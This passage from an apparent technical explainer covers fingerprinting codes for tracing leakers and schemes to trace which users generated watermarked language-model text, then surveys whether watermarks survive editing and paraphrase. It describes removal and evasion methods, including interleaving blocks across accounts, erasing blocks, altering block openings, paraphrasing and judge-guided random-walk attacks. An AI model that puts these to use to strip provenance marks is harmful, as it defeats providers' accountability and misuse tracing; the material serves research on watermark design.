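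$$\frac{\lambda\,(c\log c)^2\log N}{1-\delta},$$

where $\lambda$ is a security parameter that sets the error rate. The length doubles if the colluders can erase half the bits, and grows tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. No finite length is enough when $\delta$ reaches 1, because nothing is left to read.

The formula leaves out constants, which Cohen and colleagues describe as very large. Even without them, the code is much longer than Tardos's because its length formula has an extra factor of $(\log c)^2$ and multiplies $\lambda$ by $\log N$, whereas Tardos's in effect adds the two. If $\lambda$ is the natural logarithm of one over the error rate, these differences alone make the code about 27 times as long for ten colluders and a billion accounts.

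Flipped bits can defeat a Tardos code more directly. The colluders' guaranteed points come from the positions where they all have a 1, which make up about a sixth of the code for ten colluders and about 5% for a hundred. If the colluders could change those bits to 0s, their total would stop growing on average. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* concludes that Tardos's code cannot tolerate a constant fraction of errors, and neither could any other code its authors knew of. The paper's own code tolerates errors in one bit out of 75.

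One defence is to lengthen the code with decoy positions where every user has the same bit. The colluders can't distinguish a decoy from an informative position where their own bits happen to match, so they waste many of their changes on decoys.

### Tracing over time

A single leak gives the tracer one codeword. If the leaks continue, the distributor can respond to each one. In 1999, Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa introduced this approach, called dynamic tracing, for pay television. The distributor watches the pirate broadcast, notes which version of each segment appears, and uses this to decide which version each subscriber gets next.

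If there is only one leaker, the distributor can find them among a billion subscribers in 30 segments by giving each of two versions of a segment to half the remaining suspects. Several leakers can confuse the search by taking turns, so the distributor has to track several groups of suspects and may need more versions of each segment.

Dynamic forms of Tardos's code need only two versions of each segment. The distributor updates all scores after each segment and disconnects any user whose score crosses the threshold. According to *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust $\ell_0$ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (2024), such an interactive code identifies the entire coalition, except with negligible probability, in a number of rounds proportional to $c^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ sets the rate of false accusations.

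The scheme can catch every colluder because their total score keeps growing while each member's score is limited. Suppose there are ten colluders, and the distributor disconnects each one soon after they reach the threshold of 5,600 points. Together they can collect only slightly more than 56,000 points. Their total grows by about 0.32 per position however few of them remain, so all ten are disconnected after roughly 175,000 positions, fewer than the 280,000 bits the original code uses to guarantee catching just one. The bound on innocent users' scores also covers the highest score they reach at any time, so checking after each segment does not increase their risk of being accused.

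Evidence also adds up across small leaks. If a group published 20,000 positions' worth of content each week, tracing would identify a member after about nine weeks, even though no single leak would be long enough to identify anyone.

The colluders can adapt too, since they see which members the distributor has disconnected. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* constructs a code that withstands such adaptation. Its length, on the order of $c^2\log(N/\varepsilon)$ for an overall failure rate of $\varepsilon$, matches an earlier result for dynamic tracing. The code also tolerates any fraction of wrong bits below one half, whereas earlier interactive codes did not tolerate even erasures.

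The code can be even shorter, with a length proportional to $c^2$ alone, if the distributor accepts falsely accusing a small fixed share of users, such as 1%. That is useful in the statistical problem the researchers designed the code for, but at that rate a provider with a billion accounts would accuse 10 million innocent people.

Dynamic tracing works only if the distributor sees the leaks while they are still happening and can cut off the users it identifies. Colluders who publish once, or who save everything and release it at the end, give the distributor no chance to respond.

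## Can such a fingerprint be written into generated text?

Colluders can find hidden bits in a film by comparing copies, because the same scene appears at the same second in each one. But a language model writes a new text for every request. If Alice and Bob ask a chatbot for the same essay, their essays will differ in most sentences even without a mark, so comparing them reveals nothing about their codewords.

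Colluders thus lose their usual method, but the provider also loses its fixed places for hiding a codeword. In a film, segment 17 can carry bit 17, but a chatbot user may generate only a paragraph, or may generate a book and reorder its chapters before publishing it. Cohen and colleagues describe a scheme that avoids the need for fixed places in a paper that first appeared as *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* (2024) and that the IEEE published in 2025. The key that marks a passage determines which bit it carries, so the passage's place in the text doesn't matter.

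### Two keys for each position

The scheme builds a fingerprint out of an ordinary watermark, which on its own supports detection but not tracing:

1. The provider generates a fingerprinting code and assigns each user a codeword of $L$ bits.
2. It creates $2L$ watermark keys, two for each position. Key (5, 0) stands for "bit 5 is 0" and key (5, 1) for "bit 5 is 1". The same set of keys serves all users.
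3. When a user requests text, the software writes it in blocks, each long enough for the detector to find a mark. For each block, it picks a position at random, looks up the user's bit at that position, and marks the block with the matching key.
4. To read a text, the tracer runs the detector with all $2L$ keys. If key (5, 1) gives a positive result, bit 5 is a 1. If neither key for a position does, the tracer records an erasure. If both do, it can record either bit.
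5. The tracer runs the code's own tracing algorithm on the resulting codeword.

In the earlier example, Alice's codeword is 101100 and Bob's is 100111. If they publish two of Alice's blocks, for positions 3 and 6, and one of Bob's, also for position 6, the detector finds keys (3, 1), (6, 0) and (6, 1). The tracer reads bit 3 as a 1 and records erasures at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. At position 6 it can choose either bit, because the colluders' codewords differ there and the marking assumption allows either. Finding both bits at position 6 also shows that at least two users contributed, since each user has only one bit at each position.

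The marking assumption depends on how well the distributor has hidden the bits when the content is a film, but for generated text most of it follows from the watermark's low false-positive rate. Suppose every colluder has a 1 at position 4. The model has never given them text marked with key (4, 0), so whatever they write is independent of that key, and the detector will almost never find that key's watermark in it. They therefore can't turn the 1 into a 0. But they can erase the bit by deleting or rewriting every block that carries key (4, 1), so the provider needs a fingerprinting code that tolerates erasures.

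The provider can also still detect its model's output in text that is much too short to trace. A single surviving block, under any of the $2L$ keys, shows that the model generated at least part of the text.

### Which blocks survive

Watermarks differ in how much editing they tolerate, so to cover many of them, Cohen and colleagues require only that the detector find the mark whenever a text approximates enough blocks of the model's output. The designer of the underlying watermark specifies what a block is, how close the approximation must be, and how many blocks are enough. If detection requires one block, tracing requires some larger number $k$, with the same definition of a block and the same tolerance for edits. For example, if a watermark could survive changes to 10% of the words in a block, the fingerprint built from it would tolerate the same changes.

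The full condition was proved for the undetectable watermark by Christ and colleagues, which requires text to be copied verbatim. It derives each block's random numbers from the block's opening words. If a user changes one word in the opening, the detector computes different numbers and finds no match with the rest of the block. A user who changes one word near the start of every block could therefore escape both detection and tracing.

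Block boundaries cause a further loss. With blocks of 200 tokens, a copied passage of up to 398 tokens may contain no complete block, because it can start just after one boundary and end just before another. Colluders who switched accounts every 150 tokens would leave no complete block anywhere, even without knowing where the boundaries were, and the theorem would give no guarantee however long their document was. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) criticises the framework for dividing each response into blocks that cannot overlap. Its own definition drops this restriction, so any sufficiently long passage can count as the model's text. This makes the desired guarantee clearer, but a provider would still need a watermark that meets it.

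### Users who ask more than once

Earlier proofs of robustness covered only one response to one prompt. In practice, users routinely read an answer, ask for changes, and choose which version to keep. Cohen and colleagues call this adaptive prompting and found that earlier work gave no robustness guarantee against it. According to Song and Shahabi, the distinction between single and adaptive prompts had gone largely unnoticed until then.

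Suppose a detector misses one response in a thousand. A user who generates a single response and publishes it has a 0.1% chance of escaping detection. A user who generates 10,000 responses will have about ten that the detector misses. If this user can tell which ones they are and publishes one of them, the chance of escape is close to 100%.

Colluders always have several responses to choose from, so a proof about tracing them has to cover adaptive prompting. Cohen and colleagues proved that the watermark by Christ and colleagues withstands adaptive prompting as long as the blocks survive verbatim, and that their own tracing scheme inherits this property from the underlying watermark.

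### Filling the positions at random

Their main theorem says that the tracer will name at least one colluder and no innocent user, except with negligible probability, if the number of surviving blocks is on the order of

$$\lambda\, c^2 (\log c)^2 \log N.$$

As before, $c$ is the coalition size, $N$ the number of users and $\lambda$ the security parameter. The underlying watermark must be undetectable and robust to adaptive prompting. The expression has the same form as the length of Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery's erasure-tolerant code, so the number of blocks needed is proportional to the codeword's length.

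The proportion is this low because the software chooses positions at random and often repeats them. Mathematicians call this a balls-into-bins problem, with blocks as the balls and positions as the bins. With 1,000 positions, about 693 blocks fill half of them, but filling all of them takes about 7,500 blocks on average. The last empty position alone takes 1,000 blocks on average, since each block has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing there.

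If the code can tolerate erasures, the tracer doesn't have to wait for the last positions. Suppose the code still works when a fraction $\delta$ of its positions are empty. Then it is enough to have

$$k^* = \min\left\{ L(\ln L + \lambda),\ \ L \ln \frac{1}{\delta - \sqrt{(\lambda + \ln 2)/(2L)}} \right\}$$

blocks, with a failure probability of at most $e^{-\lambda}$. The first expression is the number of blocks needed to fill every position. The second is the number needed to fill a fraction $1-\delta$ of them, and the square root is a margin for bad luck. It applies only when $\delta$ is larger than that margin. For long codewords the margin is small, and the second expression is close to $L \ln(1/\delta)$, or $0.69L$ if the code tolerates half its bits being empty.

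Tolerating a fraction $\delta$ of erasures lengthens the code by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$ in the formula of Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery, but it reduces the amount of text needed. If a code without erasures needs $L_0$ bits, one that tolerates 50% erasures needs $2L_0$ bits but only about $1.39L_0$ blocks of text. One that tolerates 90% needs $10L_0$ bits and about $1.05L_0$ blocks. Going beyond 50% therefore saves relatively little text and gives the detector many more keys to test.

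Providers could also start from a different code. *Making Collusion-Secure Codes (More) Robust against Bit Erasure* (Nuida, 2009) gives a general method for making any collusion-resistant code tolerate erasures. The resulting codes have lengths on the order of $c^2(\log c)^2$, the same dependence on coalition size as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

### Why colluders must not recognise the marks

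The balls-in-bins argument works only if the colluders' choice of which blocks to publish is independent of the position the provider's software chose for each block.

Suppose a code has 1,000 positions and tolerates 10% erasures, and a coalition generates 100,000 blocks, about 100 for each position. If the colluders could sort the blocks by key, they could discard every block for 101 positions and publish the remaining 89,900 or so. The tracer would recover too few bits despite the length of the text. Cohen and colleagues explain that their proof would then apply only if nearly all the text the colluders ever generated survived. That condition is useless in practice because a provider can't expect people to publish all their drafts.

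An undetectable watermark prevents this, because colluders who can't tell marked text from ordinary text can't tell two keys apart either. They can select blocks by style, length or subject, but the positions in their selection will still be random.

Most watermarks don't meet this standard. In a green-list scheme, blocks marked with the same key are more likely to use the same words after a given preceding word, and colluders with thousands of blocks could try to group them by these patterns. A distortion-free mark may not be enough either, because distortion-freeness is a property of a single response and the colluders have many. The theorem therefore wouldn't automatically cover Claude's current watermark, even if Anthropic gave it two keys for every position of a codeword.

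Undetectability also keeps colluders from finding the positions where their codewords differ, so they can't take a majority vote or write a 1 wherever possible. They can still mix blocks from several accounts, which is effectively the interleaving attack. Interleaving is close to the best attack for a large coalition, so undetectability gives the provider little extra protection against one.

### How long a document could a provider trace?

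The theorem gives only an order of magnitude, and its erasure-tolerant code has very large constants, but a shorter code allows a rough estimate. *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues, 2009) proved that 410 bits are enough for a billion users and two colluders, with an error rate of one in a million. Tardos's original code would need 14,000 bits.

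Their code for two colluders sets every bit by a fair coin toss, and the tracer accuses the user whose codeword matches the most bits. Two colluders have the same bit at about half the positions, so both match there. At each of the other positions, exactly one of them matches. So at least one colluder should match about 75% of the bits, or 308 of 410. An innocent user matches 205 on average, and the luckiest of a billion innocent users would match about 266.

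As with Tardos's code, accusing the top scorer is dangerous if the coalition is larger than planned. Ten colluders who mixed their blocks evenly would each match only about 226 of the 410 bits, and the tracer would almost certainly name someone innocent. The provider could keep the chance of any false accusation below one in a million, for a coalition of any size, by accusing only users who match at least 286 bits.

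If the provider needed to read all 410 positions, the first expression for $k^*$ would require about 8,100 blocks for a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If it instead assigned 820-bit codewords and used any 410 bits it could read, the second expression would require about 740 blocks. This estimate relies on undetectability, because the colluders must not be able to choose which 410 bits to leave out. Cohen and colleagues' proof uses a code that withstands deliberate erasures, and the code's large constants would make the requirement much higher.

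The other unknown is the length of a block. Three values cover a wide range:

- **27 tokens.** This is about the minimum for detecting verbatim text with a false-positive rate of one in a billion, at the entropy of the chat model Zephyr. The detector would have to know the model's probabilities.
- **200 tokens.** Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list is reliable at this length, but it isn't undetectable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
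- **1,400 tokens.** This is a rough figure for the watermark by Christ and colleagues, which the theorem does cover. It treats each token as a series of binary choices, about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000. Each choice adds random noise to the score, even if the outcome was nearly certain. At Zephyr's entropy of 0.776 nats per token, raising the score seven standard deviations above chance takes about $17 \times (7/0.776)^2 \approx 1{,}400$ tokens, not counting the opening.

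The same calculation for larger coalitions uses Nuida and colleagues' code lengths for four and eight colluders, again with a billion users and twice as many positions as the tracer needs to read:

| Colluders | Bits to read | Blocks | Tokens (27 per block) | Tokens (200 per block) | Tokens (1,400 per block) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 410 | 740 | 20,000 | 148,000 | 1.0 million |
| 4 | 2,360 | 3,660 | 99,000 | 732,000 | 5.1 million |
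| 8 | 11,062 | 16,150 | 436,000 | 3.2 million | 23 million |

With two colluders, the document would have to be about 16,000 words long in the most favourable case, 115,000 words (the length of a long novel) with 200-token blocks, and 800,000 words with the watermark that satisfies the theorem. A student essay or a news article would be far too short in every case. If a single user working alone copies the model's output exactly, only 45 tokens at the same entropy are needed to identify that user among a billion, according to the formula from Li and colleagues.

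Protection against collusion accounts for only part of this difference. If the provider used the same two-key construction to hide a plain 30-bit account number without that protection, it would still need about 516 blocks to fill all 30 positions with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Much of the text is needed because each bit takes a whole block and the positions are chosen at random.

The blocks can come from more than one document. A website with 200 articles of 600 words each has 120,000 words, enough for two colluders in the middle case if nearly all the blocks survive whole. But the tracer must have good reason to think the articles share a source. If it includes an unrelated article by mistake, that article's author counts as a member of the coalition, and the tracer may correctly identify them as the source of that article even though they had nothing to do with the rest.

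Short messages are harder to trace, even in large numbers. A block of 200 tokens is about 155 words, and a shorter response contains no complete block. The romance scammer in Cohen and colleagues' example might send thousands of chat messages, each shorter than a block. The provider could continue a block from one response to the next, but the block would survive only if the scammer published consecutive responses together.

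### The work of tracing

The detector must run $2L$ times, or 1,640 times for the code with 820 positions. This number grows slowly with the number of users. With ten times as many users, the tracer would need to read about 25 more bits, which would add about 100 keys.

After extracting the codeword, the tracer has to compare it with every user's codeword, so this step takes time proportional to the number of users. Li and colleagues accordingly describe detection as requiring little computation and tracing as requiring a lot. Tracing still seems manageable for a billion users. Comparing 410 bits per user takes about 7 billion operations if a computer handles 64 bits at a time, which is seconds or minutes of work. Storing a billion 820-bit codewords would take about 100 gigabytes, or the provider could regenerate them from a secret key when needed. A provider could therefore trace individual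 cases, but running the comparison on every marked page on the web would take much more computation.

### Later schemes

Several later watermarks carry more information in less text. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (2025) reports recovering a 20-bit message from 200 tokens with a match rate of 97.6%, against 49.2% for an earlier method. Its proof covers an average of 17 edits per paragraph at that length. If the same rate of 10 tokens per bit held for a 410-bit codeword, a provider would need about 4,100 tokens, or 3,200 words, to read it. But the proof covers only edits to a marked text, so it doesn't show what the extractor would do with passages from several users.

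Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) report in *Look It Up* near-perfect recovery of 16 to 24 bits from 200 tokens. They convert each message into a longer codeword from a secret codebook, and the extractor picks the codeword nearest to the bits it reads. If the codewords are random, this closely resembles Nuida and colleagues' code for two colluders, in which the tracer also picks the nearest codeword. But with 24-bit messages, enough for about 17 million users, Nuida and colleagues' formula requires codewords of about 280 bits to catch one of two colluders with an error rate of one in a thousand. A 200-token text would therefore have to carry more than one codeword bit per token.

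*SAEMark* (2025) lists collusion resistance among its goals, meaning that access to several keys should not help anyone remove or forge a mark. It generates several candidate texts and selects one that carries the user's message, so it does not need access to the model's internal probabilities. It does not claim to be cryptographically unforgeable by someone who knows the keys. This is a weaker position than Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which specifies the size of the coalition and how much text must survive.

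*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses Tardos-style codes against coalitions, and experiments on five models support this approach. But it traces copies of a model to the companies that licensed them, and its colluders average the models' weights. It would not identify which of a chatbot's users had generated a text.

For generated text, none of these later schemes replaces Cohen and colleagues' proof. A provider could still improve their scheme by changing the underlying watermark, since it works with any undetectable watermark that has the required kind of robustness. Song and Shahabi point to "ideal" pseudorandom codes, which remain readable after a limited number of errors even if the attacker has seen earlier outputs and can query the detector. The guarantee applies in full to a model that writes uniformly random bits. Real language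 models are far more predictable, and Song and Shahabi examine how much of the guarantee carries over to them.

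## Can a mark survive a full paraphrase?

Cryptographers have built watermarks that provably survive edits to a limited share of a text. No comparable proof covers rewriting every sentence, and a user who does this can escape a fingerprint without accomplices.

### Codes that look random

The undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir fails if a user changes one word near the start of every block. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) addresses this weakness with a new kind of code. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it if some symbols arrive wrong. The redundancy normally creates patterns that anyone can find, but in a pseudorandom code only someone with the key can find them. To everyone else, even a large collection of codewords looks random.

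To mark a response, the provider's software generates a fresh codeword and uses its bits to influence which words are chosen. Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 70% and word B the remaining 30%. If the next bit is 0, the software writes A. If it is 1, the software writes B with probability 60% and A otherwise. Because 0s and 1s are equally common, A still appears 70% of the time. The detector reads each A as a 0 and each B as a 1, and gets the right bit 80% of the time. So a fifth of the bits are wrong before anyone edits the text, and the code has to tolerate these errors as well as those the user's edits introduce. If the model were 99% sure of A, the detector would get only 51% of the bits right.

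In Christ and Gunn's code, the key is a secret list of small groups of positions. The software picks codewords in which every group contains an even number of 1s, then adds random errors to hide the pattern. In unmarked text, about half the groups have an even number of 1s. In marked text with groups of three and a fifth of the bits wrong, about 61% do, and the detector looks for this surplus. Larger groups are harder for an outsider to find, but errors disrupt them more easily. With groups of ten and the same error rate, the share falls to 50.3%, so the detector needs a very long list of groups.

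Christ and Gunn proved that, if the text is long enough, the resulting watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half and random deletions at any fixed rate below one. It was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate errors in a constant fraction of a text. Its secrecy depends mainly on the hardness of "learning parity with noise", a standard problem in cryptography.

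*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any mark that is both undetectable and robust needs a pseudorandom code. If a provider put such a mark on a model that writes random bits, each output would look random to outsiders, but the detector would still recognise it after some errors. Those outputs would therefore be the codewords of a pseudorandom code.

### Insertions and deletions

Inserting one word shifts every later word by one place, so a simple detector compares all of them with the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn's result for deletions requires the deletions to be random. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) says the result also requires an assumption about the language model that is unrealistic because earlier words strongly influence later ones in real language.

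Golowich and Moitra measure changes by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. In their code, each token stands for a position in a hidden codeword, so detection depends mainly on which tokens appear in the text and much less on where they appear. The mark survives edits to a constant fraction of the text, even if an attacker chooses them. But the proof requires a large vocabulary and text whose entropy is at least a fixed share of the maximum. With 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 16.6 bits per token, while real text has only about one bit per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025).

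Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed the entropy requirement. Their mark works at any fixed entropy $\alpha$ per token, but the fraction of edits it provably tolerates is on the order of $\alpha^7$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the entropy therefore cuts that fraction by a factor of about 128. This tolerance is guaranteed even against an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power, so a provider could publish its detector without weakening the guarantee. The mark's secrecy, however, relies on a new conjecture that codewords look random once the provider has shuffled their positions, relabelled their symbols and added noise. The conjecture follows from one that cryptographers had already used elsewhere, but few people have tried to break either.

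| Code | Changes | Fraction it provably tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions | Any below 1/2 |
| Christ and Gunn | Random deletions | Any below 1, under a strong assumption about the model |
| Golowich and Moitra | Edits chosen by an attacker | A constant, for very unpredictable text |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Edits chosen by an attacker who has the key | On the order of $\alpha^7$ |

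In a public-key code, anyone can generate codewords but only the holder of a secret key can detect them. A provider could use such a code to let other companies mark text without giving them the detector. Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026) built a binary one that tolerates substitutions at any rate below one sixth. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) handles insertions and deletions with a small alphabet, which no earlier public-key code did. Its codewords also carry more message bits for their length, so the detector may need less text.

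A "constant fraction" in these theorems can be very small. Golowich and Moitra note that a user could swap 5% of the words for synonyms without much harming the text, and none of the results for chosen edits guarantees that a mark on ordinary prose would survive that. They see robust marks as a defence against "honest" or "lazy" editors, such as a journalist polishing a draft or a student with an essay due in an hour. A determined opponent could use an unmarked model instead.

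### The coding limit

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved how far any such code can go. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Fixed length.** The model's output has $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $q$, and edits don't change the length.
- **Independent changes.** The attacker alters each symbol separately, without coordinating the changes.
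- **Soundness.** The detector almost never flags a string that someone chose without knowing the key.

No mark can reliably survive changes to more than a fraction $1 - 1/q$ of the symbols, even if the detector knows the prompt and the attacker does not know the key.

In the proof, the attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. On average, one replacement in $q$ equals the original, so a fraction $1 - 1/q$ of the symbols change. The result is a random string with no connection to the key. A robust detector would have to flag it, so it couldn't also be sound. Allowing more false positives hardly helps, because a detector that may flag a share $c$ of unmarked strings still misses about $1-c$ of the altered ones. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at every rate below the limit, so the theorem can't be improved under these assumptions.

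For bits, the limit is one half. Flipping half the bits at random is the same as replacing all of them with random bits, so a user can't remove the mark this way and keep half the text. In the 70/30 example, the detector reads 80% of the bits correctly. That figure falls to 65% if an editor replaces half the words without using the key, and to 53% if the editor replaces 90% of them. It reaches 50% only when none of the original choices are left.

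For whole tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 99.999%. An attacker who replaced tokens at random would produce gibberish long before reaching that limit. The theorem therefore does not settle whether someone can replace all the wording and keep the text useful.

### When only the meaning is left

A good paraphrase does exactly that. Imagine someone who reads a marked text, takes notes on what it means, puts the text away and writes a new version from the notes. The key influenced the marked text, the marked text determined the notes, and the notes are all that the new version has in common with the original. Write $K$ for the key, $M$ for the meaning and $Y$ for the new version. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives

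$$I(K; Y) \le I(K; M),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Processing can lose information about the key but can't create it. Li and colleagues apply the same principle to the marked text itself: no detector can recover more about the user than the provider's software put in.

If the meaning of a text is independent of the key, a full paraphrase of it is too. Any detector will then flag the paraphrase only as often as it flags an unrelated person's writing, no matter how the mark is designed or how much computing power the provider has. Tracing is limited in the same way, because identifying one account among a billion would require the meaning alone to carry about 30 bits of information about the account.

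In fingerprinting-code terms, a full paraphrase erases every position. Cohen and colleagues' scheme would need roughly 740 surviving blocks to trace two colluders among a billion users. If paraphrasing destroyed 99% of the blocks at random, the colluders would have to publish 74,000 blocks, or about 11 million words at 200 tokens per block, before the tracer had enough. If paraphrasing destroyed every block, the tracer couldn't identify even one user working alone, however long the text.

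Most real paraphrases are less thorough than this. They keep names, numbers, quotations, stock phrases and often the order of the sentences, and a detector can add up small traces over a long text. Suppose 55% of the tokens in a paraphrase of green-list text are still green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The z-score is only 1.4 at 200 tokens, but at 1,600 tokens it reaches 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

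### Putting the mark in the meaning

The inequality also suggests that a mark could survive if the key affects what the text means. Suppose a user asks for a short story, and the software uses the account's key to choose the heroine's name, the town and six other details, each from 16 equally likely options. Each choice carries 4 bits. A faithful paraphrase would keep all eight details, and their 32 bits would in principle be enough to distinguish a billion accounts.

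Sentence-level marks, such as the recent *AliMark* (2026) and the earlier SemStamp, apply this idea more generally. SemStamp represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in a mathematical space and uses a key to divide the space into permitted and forbidden regions. If a sentence falls in a forbidden region, the model writes another. A paraphrase should land near the original point, and so usually in the same region.

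The drawback is that a text has far fewer sentences than words. If half the space is permitted, each sentence provides at most one bit of evidence, so a false-positive rate of one in a billion requires at least 30 sentences. If paraphrasing leaves only 80% of the sentences in permitted regions, the detector needs about 100. A paraphraser can split and merge sentences, which changes the units the detector examines. The method also can do little with a factual answer that has only one correct meaning.

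*OpenStamp* (2026) describes SIR, another mark aimed at paraphrase, as a green-list mark that computes the list from the meaning of the preceding text. With an ordinary green list, changing one word can change the colour of the next word, even if the user leaves that word alone. With SIR, the words a paraphraser keeps usually stay the same colour. But the paraphraser chooses the new words without knowing the key, so they are green only as often as chance predicts. SIR should therefore help against partial rewriting but do little against a complete rewrite.

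Marks in the meaning are also vulnerable because users often don't need to preserve the meaning. Someone who wanted a short story, for example, may not mind if the town's name changes.

### "Watermarks in the Sand"

A student with a marked essay can replace it with any other essay that would get the same grade, not only a paraphrase. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) builds an impossibility theorem on this observation. It calls a mark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and proves that strong marks are impossible under the following premises.

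The attacker can score the quality of any response to the prompt. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that checking a response is usually no harder than writing one, so a model good enough to write the text should be able to judge it. The marked model could serve as the judge.

**A source of small changes.** The attacker can make small changes to a response, each with at least a fixed probability $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$ of not lowering its quality. The changes may often lower quality, because the judge catches the ones that do. This premise fails if the prompt has only one good answer, but then the provider can't vary the answer to embed a mark either.

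The attacker makes one small random change at a time, moving from one good response to another. The **mixing** premise is that a series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other, and that after some number of steps, $t$, the attacker's current response no longer depends on the starting one.

The theorem also assumes that the detector has a false-positive rate $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ for text written without the key. After $t$ steps, the final text depends on the judge and the source of changes, which are both independent of the key, so the detector flags it with a probability of only about $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. This is the data-processing argument again, with "a good answer to the prompt" in place of the meaning, and fingerprints fail for the same reason.

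In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about $(1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, where $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$ is the false-positive rate, and it tries a number of changes at most proportional to $t/\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$. With a 10% false-positive rate, it succeeds about 45% of the time. The one half appears because this version assumes mixing only among responses of at least median quality. If mixing also holds among weaker responses, the success probability approaches $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

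The theorem gives no value for $t$, and strong marks would be safe in practice if the attacker needed a billion steps. So Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news passages from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average z-score for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and two other marks fell to similar levels. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. The judge was essential to this result. When the small model that proposed the changes wrote whole passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text in all 40 comparisons.

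### "Sandcastles in the Storm"

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the premises separately on a larger scale. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write 270 texts with three marks: a green list, SIR and Adaptive, which alters only the less predictable words. They then applied seven kinds of change, from swapping single words to rewriting the whole document.

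To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the attack had mixed, the result would have held no trace of its starting text, and the model could only have guessed. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models got the rest right.

This result shows that the attack did not meet the theorem's premise. Mixing guarantees removal, but a mark can also disappear without it, long before the text becomes unrecognisable. An ordinary paraphrase has the same meaning as its original, so the two are easy to match, but the paraphrase may contain no trace of the mark.

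Next, they asked people to compare 795 altered texts with the originals and checked whether automatic judges gave the same answers. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%, where 100% would be perfect agreement. An attack uses its judge at every step, so these errors accumulate.

The most direct evidence is that the attacks removed the mark in 26.1% of cases on average. Human reviewers found that about 60% of the texts they examined from successful attacks were worse than the originals, which reduced the average success rate to 10.5%.

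The averages understate the risk, however, because an attacker would not choose a method at random. The most effective method against SIR succeeded in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review. Against Adaptive, the best result after review was 18%. The figures after review are rough, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of mark and method. The researchers counted a mark as removed only if its score fell to a level that about 2.3% of unmarked texts would exceed. A provider that wanted to accuse someone would need a much higher threshold, and more of the altered texts would fall below it.

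Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small changes can turn any good response into any other without passing through bad ones. If the prompt asks for a story, both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be good responses, but a chain of small changes from one to the other would pass through many incoherent mixtures. The good responses may therefore form separate groups. This is a fair objection to the theorem as stated, but an attacker only needs to reach an unmarked text in the group where the attack began.

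### Program code

The premise about a judge is especially doubtful for software. A changed program is useful only if it still works, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Tests cover only some inputs. For these reasons, *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the premises of *Watermarks in the Sand* do not suit code.

That does not make marks in code any safer, because some changes, such as renaming a variable consistently, preserve a program's behaviour by design. Nobody needs a judge to check the result. *Disappearing Ink* contains a separate impossibility theorem for marks that depend on short sequences of tokens, including green lists and SynthID. The theorem groups together working programs that behaviour-preserving changes can turn into one another, and assumes that the detector flags unmarked programs at the same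 rate in every group. Under this assumption, enough random changes of this kind raise the detector's miss rate to about $1-\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. The assumption held in 96% of the 1,620 groups that the researchers tested.

They also ran existing code-obfuscation tools on marked programs in two programming languages. The detectors' AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random marked program above a random unmarked one, fell to around 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Developers routinely use some tools of this kind to shrink code before publishing it, so a program can lose its mark without anyone trying to remove it.

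### What better open-weight models change

Improvements in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make most of these premises easier to meet. Better models are likely to be better judges, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could make the attack practical. Better models can also make larger changes without loss of quality, which helps with mixing because each step moves further and can jump between islands.

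At the extreme, the open-weight model could write an equally good response from scratch, removing all dependence on the marked text in one step. But then the user would have no reason to use the marked model. Harel-Canada and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the attacker's model to be much weaker than the marked one.

Rewording a text is often easier than writing it. A weaker model may be able to rephrase a legal analysis that it could not have written. The user then keeps the substance of the stronger model's answer, while the mark disappears with the original wording. So a provider can't rely on its lead over open-weight models to protect a mark in the choice of words.

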